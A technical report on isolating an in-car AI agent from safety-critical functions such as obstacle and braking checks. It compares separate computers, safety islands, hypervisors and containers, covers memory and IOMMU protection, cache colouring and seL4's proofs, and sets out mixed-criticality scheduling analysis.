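Once the agent has no part in the safety function, the carmaker can choose how much hardware and software the two share. The most cautious choice is to give the agent a separate computer. The agent then can't overwrite the obstacle check's data or use up its memory bandwidth, and either computer can crash without stopping the other. They still share a network and usually a power supply. In the Jeep attack, the attackers crossed from one chip to another over the link between them. CentOS's *Mixed criticality concepts and design*, documentation by the software company Red Hat, therefore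 goes too far when it describes separate devices as a guarantee that a failure in one won't affect a safety-critical system in another.

A separate computer adds the cost of a chip, memory, a circuit board and cable. The parts supplier Aptiv says in *The Next Step in Mixed-Criticality Processing* that running the instrument cluster and infotainment on one chip saves 20% of system cost. Aptiv sells such systems, and the figure doesn't cover driver assistance. The newsletter automotivecloudwatch argues that the Japanese manufacturers and suppliers who kept safety functions apart from general-purpose computers, while others merged them, were responding rationally to risk.

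A safety island keeps some of that separation on a single chip. Texas Instruments' Jacinto 7 family of automotive chips has one. The company's own *Safety Architectural Overview* (2022) describes a pair of small processor cores that can run in lockstep, executing the same instructions so that the hardware can detect a mismatch. The company rates the island for ASIL D against random hardware faults and the rest of the chip for up to ASIL B. These ratings assume that the customer adds the recommended diagnostics and follows the conditions of use.

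Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* (2022) adds that the island, with its own power, clock and reset, can continue its safety functions if the rest of the chip crashes, hangs or restarts. Hardware firewalls check requests from other parts of the chip and block those that the customer's settings don't allow. Texas Instruments (2020) recommends internal serial links for most communication between the two sides. The island also has its own CAN connections, so it can tell other control units that the main part of the chip has failed.

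The island's cores are too small to run everything a carmaker might want to protect. Dutt, Visalli and colleagues describe a camera system in *Leverage Jacinto™ 7 Processors Functional Safety Features for Automotive Designs* in which the neural networks that recognise objects and free space run in the main part of the chip. The island checks each step and makes the final safety decision. An agent on this chip would also run in the main part. The island would protect the final decision from the agent, but the agent could still slow the object recognition on which that decision depends. On some Jacinto chips, the island's programs can use main memory when the island's own memory is too small, but they may then have to wait for the agent too.

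Dutt and colleagues, all at Texas Instruments, claim that an island saves the cost of an external microcontroller and avoids the processor load of a hypervisor. An island is less flexible, though, because the carmaker has to fit its most critical software into a few small cores. A carmaker can also combine an island with a hypervisor, as in Qualcomm's Ride Flex.

A virtual machine gives the agent its own operating system on shared hardware. If that operating system crashes, the others can keep running. The hypervisor controls which memory addresses each operating system can reach, which prevents the agent from writing to the others' memory. They still share the hypervisor, memory bandwidth and often the accelerators. The ID.4 researchers escaped from a virtual machine through its interface with the host, so the protection depends on how secure that interface is.

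Aptiv, which owns the hypervisor maker Wind River, favours this approach. It says that cockpit controllers have used virtual machines since 2018 to run an ASIL B instrument cluster beside a QM Android system. Aptiv concedes that it is harder to add driver assistance, which needs a fail-safe design and more accelerators. Each virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system and takes time to start. A carmaker that frequently updates its agent may also have to do more retesting. Aptiv says that ASIL D systems need retesting after every update, and that a change to the cockpit would mean retesting the whole system unless the software is further divided into containers.

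Containers share the most, because they run on the same operating system as everything else. A container is a group of programs that can access only the files and devices assigned to them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this boundary. Red Hat sells a version of Linux for cars that runs QM software alongside software rated up to ASIL B on a single kernel, and its safety certificate covers running the two together. Red Hat claims that this starts faster and needs less memory than virtual machines. An agent would run in a preconfigured area called the QM partition. According to CentOS, safety programs can detect and stop programs in the partition, but those programs can't detect or interfere with anything outside it. If memory runs short, the kernel can shut down the whole partition.

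Red Hat's *Pioneering efficient automotive mixed-criticality software design* outlines a demonstration with the software company Vector on a Qualcomm SA8775P. A program that generates heavy load disturbs a simulated driver-assistance application when the program runs as safety software, but not when it runs in the QM partition. The document gives no measurements. It describes limits on the partition's processor time and memory but none on memory bandwidth, the resource a language model uses most heavily. A Red Hat data sheet lists the Qualcomm chip as supported hardware but marks only a Renesas chip as within the scope of the safety certification.

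### The dispute over Linux

The main objection to containers is that every program relies on the same very large kernel. Nvidia is developing its own hardened version of Linux, and Stoppa (2025), who works there, explains the problem in *Achieving ASIL B Qualified Linux while minimizing expectations from upstream kernel*. Linux is a monolithic kernel, meaning its components run together with no barriers between them. An error in a device driver that only the infotainment system uses can therefore corrupt data that a safety function depends on. Linux's developers also don't work from the formal requirements that safety standards expect.

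Wind River, which sells a competing operating system, puts the kernel at more than 30 million lines of code in *Balancing Operating Systems for Safety-Critical Applications*. Any one car uses only a fraction of that code, and Red Hat removes parts it doesn't need. Red Hat says that the kernel code used by safety applications has ASIL B qualification and that it analyses the rest for interference. It also sends the kernel many unusual requests from the QM side, measures delays under stress, and requires an external hardware watchdog as a last safeguard.

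The certifier, exida, said that Red Hat's Linux product met its standard for ASIL B. Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025) found that Red Hat had treated Linux's manual pages as the specification, drawn requirements from them and written tests. Red Hat had apparently yet to trace each requirement through the design and code to a test. The blog nevertheless predicts more such certifications, some at higher levels. According to the mailing-list post *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, an earlier project with sponsors including BMW and Intel worked on certifying Linux for three years and reported that success was "in reach" but not achieved.

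The critics' case is strongest at ASIL D. The newsletter automotivecloudwatch argues that a safety case at that level needs a small boundary whose code people can fully analyse, and that a general-purpose kernel with tens of millions of lines can't provide one. Its argument concerns KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and follows the disclosure of Januscape, a flaw that lets a virtual machine corrupt its host's memory. The same reasoning applies to containers, which depend even more directly on the kernel. Fixing one flaw doesn't restore confidence in the boundary, and each kernel update may require new safety evidence. The newsletter proposes keeping Linux for AI services and applications, and using a safety island, a separate controller or a small certified hypervisor for the ASIL D boundary. It acknowledges that these cost more and gain features more slowly.

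Red Hat doesn't claim ASIL D for its kernel. In its documentation, it places ASIL D software in a separate virtual machine with another operating system, and recommends virtual machines where a carmaker needs strong hardware-based isolation. The software company Codethink claims more for its Linux-based system. It reports in exida's *Codethink Announces World’s First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (2025) that exida validated its safety argument for systems up to ASIL D. The safety specialist Ladkin replied in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* (2025) that he could not tell from the assessment exactly what the system was suitable for.

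Stoppa thinks higher safety levels are possible if engineers add barriers inside the kernel. His design sorts memory into pools by safety level and uses the processor's memory protection to stop less critical code from writing to a more critical pool. Engineers can test this by attempting a forbidden write and checking that the hardware blocks it. Nvidia spent four years looking for a product that met its requirements and found none, though it now has an interest in promoting its own product.

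Elektrobit's *Reframing the uncertifiable* proposes leaving the kernel uncertified and supervising it with a separate monitor. Elektrobit, which sells this arrangement, argues that a faulty update then affects only reliability or availability, not safety. This argument holds for a function that can safely stop. But Becker and colleagues count the unexpected loss of lane centring on a bend as a hazard in itself, so there the argument holds only if another system can take over the steering or the driver has enough warning.

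A container may therefore be adequate for an agent that shares a chip with a rear-view camera or automatic headlights, if those functions need no more than ASIL B and the carmaker also controls memory bandwidth. An agent that shares a chip with braking or steering needs a stronger boundary. The table compares the four placements. Its safety-island row assumes that the safety function runs entirely on the island.

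| Where the agent runs | Can it change the safety function's memory? | Can it delay the safety function? | Can it send a harmful command that it has permission to send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computer | No, unless the link lets it alter the other computer's software or data | Not through shared memory or processors; heavy network traffic still can | Yes |
| Same chip, beside a safety island | No, if the carmaker configures the firewalls correctly | Very little while the function uses only the island's own resources; yes if it needs main memory or results from the rest of the chip | Yes, unless the island checks the command first |
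| Virtual machine | No, unless the hypervisor has a flaw or the carmaker configures it wrongly | Yes, through memory bandwidth and shared accelerators, even with reserved processor time | Yes |
| Container on a shared operating system | No, unless an error anywhere in the shared kernel opens a way | Yes, through memory bandwidth, accelerators and the kernel itself | Yes |

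## Separating memory and devices

A hypervisor controls how the processor finds memory, which lets it stop an agent from overwriting the obstacle check's data. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor converts to real addresses in the memory chips using tables. The tables map memory in blocks called pages, usually of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). When a hypervisor is present, the processor converts each address twice, and the hypervisor controls the second conversion. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) describes how this works on Arm processors, the usual kind in cars.

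### One memory access, step by step

Suppose the agent's program writes to page 12 of its own memory. The guest operating system, which runs inside the agent's virtual machine, keeps a table that converts page 12 to page 3,000 of the virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor's table converts page 3,000 to page 803,000 of the physical memory. The processor uses both tables and writes the data to page 803,000.

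In this example, the hypervisor has given the agent's virtual machine 1.5 million pages, or about 6 gigabytes, which occupy real pages 800,000 to 2,299,999. The obstacle check stores the distance to a pedestrian in real page 200,000. An attacker who has taken over the guest operating system can rewrite the guest's table so that page 12 maps to page 200,000. But the hypervisor's table then converts page 200,000 to real page 1,000,000, which also belongs to the agent.

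If the attacker tries page 1,600,000 instead, the hypervisor's table for the agent has no entry for it. The processor abandons the write and hands control to the hypervisor, which can stop the virtual machine or report an error to the guest. The attacker can't reach the pedestrian's distance with any page number, because no entry in that table points to the page that stores it.

The same table controls access to devices. A processor operates a camera or a network port by reading and writing control registers at particular addresses, so the agent can't operate the camera if the hypervisor leaves the camera's registers out of the table. Every virtual machine also needs the part of the chip that distributes interrupts, the signals that devices and timers use to get a core's attention. The hypervisor leaves this part out of every table so that it can catch each attempted access and carry out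 only the requests that concern the virtual machine's own interrupts.

The protection depends on the hypervisor's table being correct. If an engineer enters a wrong page range, the system may run without any error until the agent writes to the wrong place. Virtual machines also usually exchange messages through memory that appears in both of their tables, so the safety function has to treat whatever it reads there as untrusted.

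### Accelerators need their own check

A graphics or AI accelerator reads a model's parameters from memory without going through a processor core, so the core's tables don't restrict it. The driver in the agent's virtual machine gives the accelerator a list of addresses to read and write. Without a separate restriction on those addresses, a faulty or hostile driver could make the accelerator overwrite the obstacle check's data, although the same write from a core would fail.

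Chip designers therefore put an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) between such devices and memory. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025) explains that on Arm chips each request carries a number identifying the device that sent it. The IOMMU uses that device's table to convert the address, and blocks the request if the table doesn't permit it. The hypervisor would list only the agent's memory in the table for the agent's accelerator.

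An IOMMU can also cause delays because devices share its small cache of recently used conversions, and one busy device can push out another's entries. Costa and colleagues measured this on a development board by having one device copy 16 bytes at a time, first alone and then while a virtual machine kept eight other copying channels busy. The extra traffic lengthened the average copy by 5% with the IOMMU off and by 47% with it on. In the worst case they recorded with it on, at a higher clock speed, a copy took 1.79 times as long as the slowest one without the extra traffic.

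Each copy took about 100 nanoseconds longer regardless of its size, so copies of 4 KiB hardly slowed down. The delay would barely affect an agent that reads its parameters in large blocks, but it might noticeably slow a safety function that fetches many small sensor readings.

Designers can instead place checkers next to the memory or device they protect. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) evaluates such checkers for chips based on RISC-V, an open alternative to Arm's processor design, and reports that the delay the checkers add stays short and predictable as the system grows.

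### Dedicating or dividing an accelerator

Obstacle detection often uses neural networks, so the agent and the safety function may both need an AI accelerator. The simplest arrangement is to give each its own. The IOMMU's table for the safety function's accelerator then maps only that function's memory, and a long request from the agent can't keep that accelerator busy. But the carmaker has to pay for a second accelerator, which may be idle much of the time.

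Dividing one accelerator between two functions is harder. If all its requests carry the same identifying number, the IOMMU can't distinguish one function's requests from the other's. Either it allows access to both functions' memory all the time, or its table has to change between jobs. Some hardware avoids this by giving each channel its own number, as it did for the copying channels in Costa and colleagues' experiment. Even then, the designer has to prevent one function from reading data that the other left inside the accelerator, and limit how long an obstacle check can wait for the agent's current job to finish.

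Software can also share one device among several virtual machines. In January 2026, Peixoto (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/6] virt*, proposed Linux drivers that let virtual machines on the Bao hypervisor share devices this way. A safety function that shared a device this way would depend on the software that passes on its requests, and that software would have to meet the function's safety level.

Little evidence exists on how well an agent and a safety function could share a divided accelerator. Costa and colleagues used simple copying engines rather than an AI accelerator, and Martins and Pinto gave each virtual machine only a serial port. They also found that none of the four hypervisors they studied managed the memory traffic of devices. Researchers have begun to build chips that run both kinds of software. *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge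 Applications* (2025) describes a chip that its designers believe is the first to combine safety features, predictable timing and programmable accelerators, but it is a small research chip that uses less than 1.2 watts. For now, a carmaker can make a much simpler argument for a dedicated accelerator.

### Assigning everything at start-up

Hypervisors in data centres constantly move processor time and memory between virtual machines to keep the hardware busy, which makes it hard to predict how much of either a safety function will have at a given moment. Static partitioning avoids the problem by assigning cores, memory and devices once, when engineers build the system or it starts. Each virtual processor gets a physical core to itself, each virtual machine gets fixed memory, and each device and its interrupts belong to one virtual machine. *Jiao* (2026), a paper on robot software, notes that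 this removes unpredictable allocation decisions from time-critical work.

Partitioning the hardware makes it less flexible. The obstacle check can't use the agent's cores even when the agent is idle, and engineers may have to redraw the partitions if an update includes a larger model.

Some resources are also difficult to assign to one partition. The agent's virtual machine may need to change the clock speed of its accelerator, but the register for this may be on the same page as the camera's clock register, and the hypervisor can only grant access to whole pages. Martins and Pinto suggest that the hypervisor should make such changes for the virtual machine, which means adding driver code to the hypervisor.

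The four open-source hypervisors in their comparison take different approaches:

| Hypervisor | How the virtual machines start | What else they all depend on, besides firmware | Lines of code in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailhouse | Linux starts first, then installs Jailhouse beneath itself | The initial Linux system, which loads the other virtual machines | About 12,000, including its Linux module |
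| Xen without a control domain | Xen starts them directly | Nothing, unless the designer restores the control domain for extra features | About 67,000 |
| Bao | Bao starts them directly | Nothing | About 8,400 |
| seL4 with its virtual machine monitor | The seL4 kernel starts separate programs, each of which runs one virtual machine | The program that hands out access rights at start-up | About 15,000 for the kernel and 40,000 for the monitor |

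Siemens's Jailhouse hypervisor stays small by leaving the complicated work of starting the hardware to Linux. But Martins and Pinto argue that this initial Linux system remains privileged. An assessor would then have to consider Linux even for a safety function that runs in another virtual machine, and would face the same dispute over certifying Linux as with containers.

Xen originally served desktops and data centres, where a privileged virtual machine called the control domain manages the others. The chipmaker Xilinx led work on a version for embedded systems that can run without a control domain. Bao, released in 2020, is a thin layer written specifically for static partitioning.

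seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it keeps only the most basic functions in the privileged part of the system and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. One of these, the virtual machine monitor, provides what a guest operating system expects from a computer. Each virtual machine has its own monitor, so a flaw in the agent's monitor doesn't expose the safety function's memory. Martins and Pinto used the monitor from CAmkES, a framework for building systems on seL4.

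### The 2023 comparison

Martins and Pinto ran all four on the same development board, a Xilinx ZCU104 with four Arm Cortex-A53 cores at 1.2 GHz. The cores share a 1 MiB cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. They ran short test programs that imitate embedded tasks, such as airbag control, on Linux on a single core. In some runs, a neighbouring virtual machine with two cores wrote continuously to a block of memory as large as the cache. They also measured the delay between a timer interrupt and the program's response, which was about 0.2 microseconds without a hypervisor.

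| Hypervisor | Extra running time, no neighbour | Extra running time, memory-hungry neighbour | Average interrupt delay, no neighbour | Average interrupt delay, memory-hungry neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailhouse | Under 1% | Up to about 105% | 1.1 µs | 7.7 µs |
| Xen | Under 1% | Up to about 105% | 2.8 µs | 23 µs |
| Bao | Under 1% | Up to about 105% | 0.8 µs | 7.3 µs |
| seL4 with monitor | Up to 7% | Up to 125% | 9.4 µs | 86 µs |

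The hypervisors themselves therefore add little running time. seL4's monitor was slower mainly because it didn't support 2 MiB pages. With larger pages, the address conversions that the processor stores cover more memory, so it searches the tables less often. The other three hypervisors slowed down by a similar amount when Martins and Pinto turned off large pages.

The neighbour had a far larger effect. Some test programs took more than twice as long, although the neighbour could not read or change any of their data. It kept replacing their data in the shared cache, so they had to fetch it again from main memory. An obstacle check that normally finishes with 30% of its time to spare would miss its deadline if it slowed down this much.

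The interrupt delays matter little for a car's slower functions, because a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels just over a millimetre in 86 microseconds. But a motor controller that repeats its work every millisecond would lose almost a tenth of each cycle. The delay figures are also averages, and a safety case needs an upper limit.

Jailhouse and Bao could avoid most of the delay by letting interrupts go directly to the virtual machine, which reduced the delay to about 0.21 microseconds without the neighbour. However, the hypervisor can then do very little with devices itself. Only Xen and Bao delivered interrupts in the correct priority order.

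Starting a Linux virtual machine alongside a small real-time system under Bao also increased the real-time system's start-up time from 1.7 to 5.7 seconds. Most of that time was spent loading the virtual machines' files into memory before the hypervisor ran. Designers of a car with a large agent would therefore want to load the safety function first.

Martins and Pinto contacted representatives of all four projects and repeated some experiments after their comments, but the comparison still has limits. The neighbouring workload was not a language model, and they didn't tune it to cause the greatest possible slowdown. They repeated the performance and interrupt tests on a second chip only for Bao, with consistent results. They also left out commercial hypervisors, partly because they lacked the licences, so the table has no figures for carmakers that use one.

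### Giving each partition its own part of the cache

Cache colouring prevents one partition from replacing another's data in a shared cache. A page's address determines which part of the cache can hold its data, and all pages that use the same part have the same "colour". If the hypervisor assigns pages of different colours to the agent and the obstacle check, the cache holds their data in separate parts.

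Xen Project's *Xen cache coloring user guide* explains how to calculate the number of colours, using as its example the type of processor and cache in the 2023 comparison. The 1 MiB cache has 16 equal sections, called ways, of 64 KiB each. Dividing the size of a way by the 4 KiB page size gives 16 colours. The colours repeat every 16 pages, so pages 0, 16 and 32 have one colour and pages 1, 17 and 33 have the next. Each colour covers 64 KiB of the cache and a sixteenth of the memory.

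That link between cache and memory is awkward for a language model. In a system with 8 GiB of memory and 16 colours, each colour comes with 512 MiB. A model that runs on the processor cores and has 5 gigabytes of parameters needs ten colours to hold them, which also gives it ten sixteenths of the cache. The cache helps it little, because it reads through its parameters in order and rarely finds them still in the cache. The obstacle check, which might benefit from more cache, has to split the other six colours with the hypervisor and everything else. If it gets three, it takes up 1.5 GiB of memory even if it needs only 50 megabytes.

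Colouring also rules out large pages, since each 2 MiB page contains all 16 colours. Together with the smaller cache, this slowed Martins and Pinto's test programs by up to about 20% even without a neighbour running. With the neighbour running, colouring reduced one image-processing program's slowdown from about 105% to 58%. The remaining slowdown came from other shared parts, such as the connections to main memory, which need separate limits on memory bandwidth.

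Interrupt delays improved more, but only after the hypervisor got its own cache colour. Bao's delay then fell almost to what it was without a neighbour, while Xen's fell from 23 to 6.3 microseconds.

Only some chips allow colouring. Xen's version needs a cache whose colours follow a simple, regular pattern, and the guide lists three older Arm cores on which it works. The guide also warns of worse performance on systems with a lot of memory. With colouring on, an engineer can't choose exactly which region of memory a virtual machine receives. Newer Arm designs offer hardware controls that divide the cache without tying it to memory allocation, and Martins and Pinto urge hypervisor developers to support them.

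### What has changed since 2023

The comparison describes versions that are now more than three years old. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has changed Jailhouse's code since January 2023. The results may still hold, but a carmaker that chose Jailhouse would have to maintain it alone.

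Bao reached version 2.0.0 in March 2026. An earlier release added support for Armv8-R, a type of Arm processor for real-time work, and for IOMMUs on RISC-V chips, according to the Bao Project's *Releases*.

Xen has changed in ways that matter for certification. In 2023 Martins and Pinto had to install its cache colouring themselves because it was still an unofficial addition. Xen Project (2025) included it in version 4.20, along with automatic checks for 90 rules from MISRA C, a set of coding rules for safety-critical software. According to the Linux Foundation's *Xen Project Announces Xen 4.20 Release with Enhanced Security and Performance*, the developers also wrote 43 requirements as a step towards safety certification. A certifier needs such requirements to judge whether the code does what it should, and none of the four projects supplied them in 2023.

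Martins and Pinto expected a newer seL4 framework, now called Microkit, to replace CAmkES, but the seL4 Foundation still releases both. *Microkit Release 2.0.0* (seL4 Foundation, 2025) added support for virtual machines with several virtual processors. The slow results in the comparison come largely from the CAmkES monitor, so they are a poor guide to the performance of a system built with Microkit.

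### What seL4's proofs cover

seL4 is the only one of the four with a mathematical proof of its code, but the proof covers the kernel rather than everything that runs on it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes several linked proofs. The central one, functional correctness, shows that the kernel's C code does what a formal specification requires. It rules out crashes of the kernel and common flaws such as writing past the end of a list. Proofs about the specification then show that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality, so a program can't change or read data without permission. On some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled program matches the C code.

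Integrity matters most for an agent. If the designer hasn't given the agent's virtual machine access to the obstacle check's memory, the kernel won't let it write there. The proofs don't show that the designer granted the right permissions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that verification engineers have finished the integrity and confidentiality proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. Barry (2026), who works on the proofs, says they include the virtual processors that guest operating systems use.

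seL4's proofs depend on assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that the hardware works correctly, along with about 340 lines of low-level Arm code, about 1,200 lines that run at start-up, and the code that manages caches and stored address translations. The Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, but developers have found faults in the code around it.

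seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one in cache management on 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough permissions could use it to crash the whole system, even in a verified configuration, because the proof assumes that this code is correct. The developers then audited code outside the proofs for version 17.0.0 and, according to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, fixed a number of problems that the AI company Anthropic had reported.

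seL4's proofs assume that devices with direct access to memory are absent or behave correctly. On a car chip that runs an agent, the AI accelerator is such a device. An IOMMU can confine it, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions includes one. The carmaker therefore needs other evidence that the IOMMU and the code that sets it up work properly.

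The proofs also apply only to a kernel running on a single core, whereas static partitioning normally spreads virtual machines across several cores. Engineers are working on a proof for a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof for the third quarter of 2028.

The proofs mostly don't cover timing either. A special version of seL4 can limit each program's processor time. That version's functional correctness proof is complete for RISC-V but not yet for 64-bit Arm. No proof establishes a limit on how much the agent can slow the obstacle check through the cache or main memory.

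The virtual machine monitor is unverified too, and a faulty one can stop or corrupt its own virtual machine. If the obstacle check runs in a virtual machine, its safety depends on that monitor, which had about 40,000 lines of code in the version Martins and Pinto examined. A designer can avoid this by running the obstacle check directly on seL4 and keeping virtual machines for the agent and other software that needs Linux. That takes more work, because seL4 provides no device drivers or file system. Heiser acknowledges that building on seL4 has required rare expertise, though the Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in production cars since 2024.

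## Reserving processor time for safety functions

The hypervisor's tables keep the agent out of the obstacle check's memory, but they don't stop it from occupying a processor core that the check needs. If the two share a core, the hypervisor also has to control when each one runs, for example by following a fixed timetable. Designers can instead give each partition its own cores.

### A repeating timetable

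ARINC 653, the avionics standard for running several applications on one computer, schedules work on two levels (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2015, *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*). Partitions take turns in a fixed cycle, and while a partition has the processor, its own tasks run in order of priority. A task stuck in a loop can therefore delay other tasks in its own partition but not tasks in other partitions. For cars, ISO 26262 also lists cyclic schedules as one measure against timing interference.

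Mignerey and colleagues read the code that implements ARINC 653 scheduling in the Xen hypervisor. Each scheduling cycle, called a major frame, contains the partitions' windows, called minor frames. A hardware timer ends every window, whatever the partition is doing. Xen rejects a schedule if any window has zero length or if the windows together are longer than the major frame. Each schedule covers a single core. Urgent maintenance work inside Xen can still interrupt a window, so an assessor has to allow for that time.

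Suppose a braking check needs 2 ms every 10 ms, a camera check needs 6 ms every 20 ms, and an agent gets the rest of the core. A 20 ms frame could look like this:

| Time in the frame | What runs | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 ms | Braking check | 2 ms |
| 2–8 ms | Camera check | 6 ms |
| 8–10 ms | Agent | 2 ms |
| 10–12 ms | Braking check | 2 ms |
| 12–20 ms | Agent | 8 ms |

The agent gets 10 ms per frame. If it has 15 ms of work ready at the start of a frame, it does 2 ms in its first window and 8 ms in its second. It then waits for the next frame to do the remaining 5 ms, and finishes 35 ms after the start of the first frame. Even an endless loop in the agent's code can't take more time, because the timer returns control to the hypervisor 10 ms and 20 ms into each frame.

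The timetable wastes time that a partition doesn't use. If the braking check finishes in 1 ms, the core idles for the other millisecond even if the agent has work waiting. Inputs may also have to wait for their partition's next window. If an image arrives just after the camera check has started at 2 ms, the check doesn't process it until its next window, from 22 to 28 ms. The result comes almost 26 ms after the image, by which time a car at 50 kilometres per hour has travelled about 36 centimetres.

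Xen has other schedulers that waste less processor time but protect safety functions less well. One, Credit, temporarily raises a virtual machine's priority when an input wakes it. Mignerey and colleagues point out that this boost applies regardless of criticality, so a background program can interrupt a safety-critical one. An agent that wakes whenever the microphone picks up speech could therefore delay the braking check.

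### Giving each partition its own cores

Under static partitioning, each partition has its own cores, so it can run whenever it has work instead of waiting for a window. But the braking check in the example uses only 20% of a core and the camera check 30%, so giving each its own core would leave both cores mostly idle. A designer could instead put both checks on one core with a timetable and give the agent the remaining cores.

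Ranking all programs on a core by criticality isn't always possible. Heiser (2026) notes in *MCS safety* that less critical work sometimes has tighter deadlines and so has to interrupt critical work. For example, an agent's speech output may stutter if it is a few milliseconds late, while a more critical camera check can wait longer. The version of the seL4 kernel that limits processor time handles this by giving each program a budget per period, so a program can interrupt more critical work only until its budget runs out. The designer still has to choose the size of each budget.

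### Vestal's model

A window or budget has to cover a task's worst-case execution time, which engineers can rarely determine exactly. In *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, Vestal (2007) conjectures that the more confidence engineers need in a time limit, the larger that limit tends to be. They might use the longest time seen in ordinary tests for a less critical task, but analyse the paths through the code and count processor cycles for the most critical ones. Vestal examined three sets of avionics tasks and found that the time limits the systems enforced averaged 21%, 72% and 34% above the longest measured times, which means that much of the reserved time normally went unused.

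Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, doubt that the conjecture holds for every method of estimating execution time, but they accept it for the most important comparison, between testing and sound code analysis. Code analysis has produced estimates within 20% of the longest observed time, but complicated caches can make them at least twice the true value.

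Vestal's model therefore gives each task several estimates. Task i has a period Tᵢ, a deadline Dᵢ no longer than the period, and a safety level Lᵢ. The levels are those of aviation, where A is the highest and D the lowest of the four, the reverse of the ASIL scale. Cᵢ(A) is the task's estimated running time at level A, and it is at least as large as Cᵢ(B), and so on down to Cᵢ(D). Each task has a fixed priority, and a task with higher priority interrupts one with lower priority. The longest time from a task's release to its completion, Rᵢ, is the smallest solution of:

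Rᵢ = Σ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ(Lᵢ)

The sum covers task i and every task j with higher priority. The brackets mean rounding up, which gives the number of times task j can start before task i finishes. To solve the equation, an engineer starts with Rᵢ = Cᵢ(Lᵢ), calculates the right-hand side, substitutes the result for Rᵢ and repeats. If the value stops changing at or below the deadline, task i will always finish on time, provided the estimates are right.

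Traditional analysis uses one running-time estimate per task. When examining a task, Vestal uses the estimates for that task's level, Lᵢ, even for more critical tasks that interrupt it. Suppose the 2 ms and 6 ms in the earlier example are high-level estimates, the low-level estimates are 1 ms and 3 ms, and the agent has the lowest priority. The high-level estimates leave the agent 10 ms in every 20 ms, because 10 + 2×2 + 6 = 20. The low-level estimates leave it 15 ms, because 15 + 2×1 + 3 = 20. If a check runs longer than its low-level estimate, the agent may be late, but both checks still meet their deadlines.

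Vestal measured the benefit by the largest factor by which all running times could grow without any task missing its deadline. His best methods raised this factor by 11%, 42% and 59% for the three sets of tasks. The two larger gains came mostly from splitting long critical tasks into short slices so that those tasks could have higher priority. He called the results suggestive but not conclusive, partly because the data had been collected for other purposes.

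The scheduling model requires a reliable limit on each program's processor time, even if the program itself is unreliable. Vestal notes that less critical programs may contain faults such as endless loops, so the operating system has to stop them when their time runs out. An agent needs the same enforced limit because its processor time depends on the length of its answer, which may be ten words or a thousand.

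### Dropping less critical work

Vestal's method doesn't drop any tasks. Burns and Davis (2022), in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, credit the idea of dropping tasks to later work by the computer scientist Sanjoy Baruah. In the version that became standard, each critical task has a low estimate of its execution time, C(LO), and a high one, C(HI). The system starts in a normal mode. If a task runs for its low estimate without finishing, the system switches to a high-criticality mode and abandons all low-criticality tasks. *Enabling Mixed criticality applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (2026) uses the same two modes for AI accelerators.

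Dropping matters most when a less critical task has a higher priority. Suppose the agent's speech output needs 3 ms every 5 ms and, having the shortest deadline, can interrupt both checks. If the checks need their high estimates, the three tasks together require 110% of the core, and the camera check misses its 20 ms deadline. Burns and Baruah, in *Towards A More Practical Model for Mixed Criticality Systems*, give the response time when the system drops low-criticality work:

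Rᵢ(HI) = Cᵢ(HI) + Σ ⌈Rᵢ(HI) / Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ(HI) + Σ ⌈Rᵢ(LO) / Tₖ⌉ · Cₖ(LO)

The first sum covers higher-priority critical tasks j, and the second covers higher-priority low-criticality tasks k. Rᵢ(LO) is the response time of task i in normal mode. The second sum counts low-criticality jobs only up to Rᵢ(LO) because any switch that affects task i must happen before then, and no low-criticality job starts after the switch. For the camera check, R(LO) is 3 + 1 + 2×3 = 10 ms. R(HI) is 6 + 2×2 + 2×3 = 16 ms, which is within the deadline.

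Engineers told Burns and Baruah that they can't simply abandon low-criticality tasks, which should continue to make some progress, and that a long-running system should be able to return to normal mode. Graydon and Bate also doubt that any task is so unimportant that it need never run again after a brief overload. Developers told them in confidence about highly critical functions that rely on input from less critical ones and can tolerate missing input only until the less critical task restarts. *Resource Efficient Isolation Mechanisms in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (2020) adds that when one critical task runs long, the others are very unlikely to do so as well, so dropping all low-criticality work is an overreaction.

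Esper and colleagues object that a safety level doesn't measure importance. Two failures can be equally deadly and hard for the driver to control, yet one gets ASIL A and the other ASIL D because the first matters only in rare situations. If the system suspends the ASIL A function to help the ASIL D function, a certifier may well conclude that the two aren't sufficiently isolated. Esper and colleagues recommend suspending only non-critical tasks. In a car, the system could then suspend a QM agent but not an ASIL A function.

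Burns and Baruah reply that a highly critical system should never leave normal mode, and that the switch is a theoretical possibility used in the analysis. They accept that the switch may happen in less critical applications, such as some in cars. For these, they propose three gentler ways to treat low-criticality tasks: giving them lower priority than all critical tasks, giving them smaller budgets, or running them less often. The system can return to normal mode when the processor is next idle. Burns and Davis list further options, including moving tasks to another processor and dropping the least important ones first.

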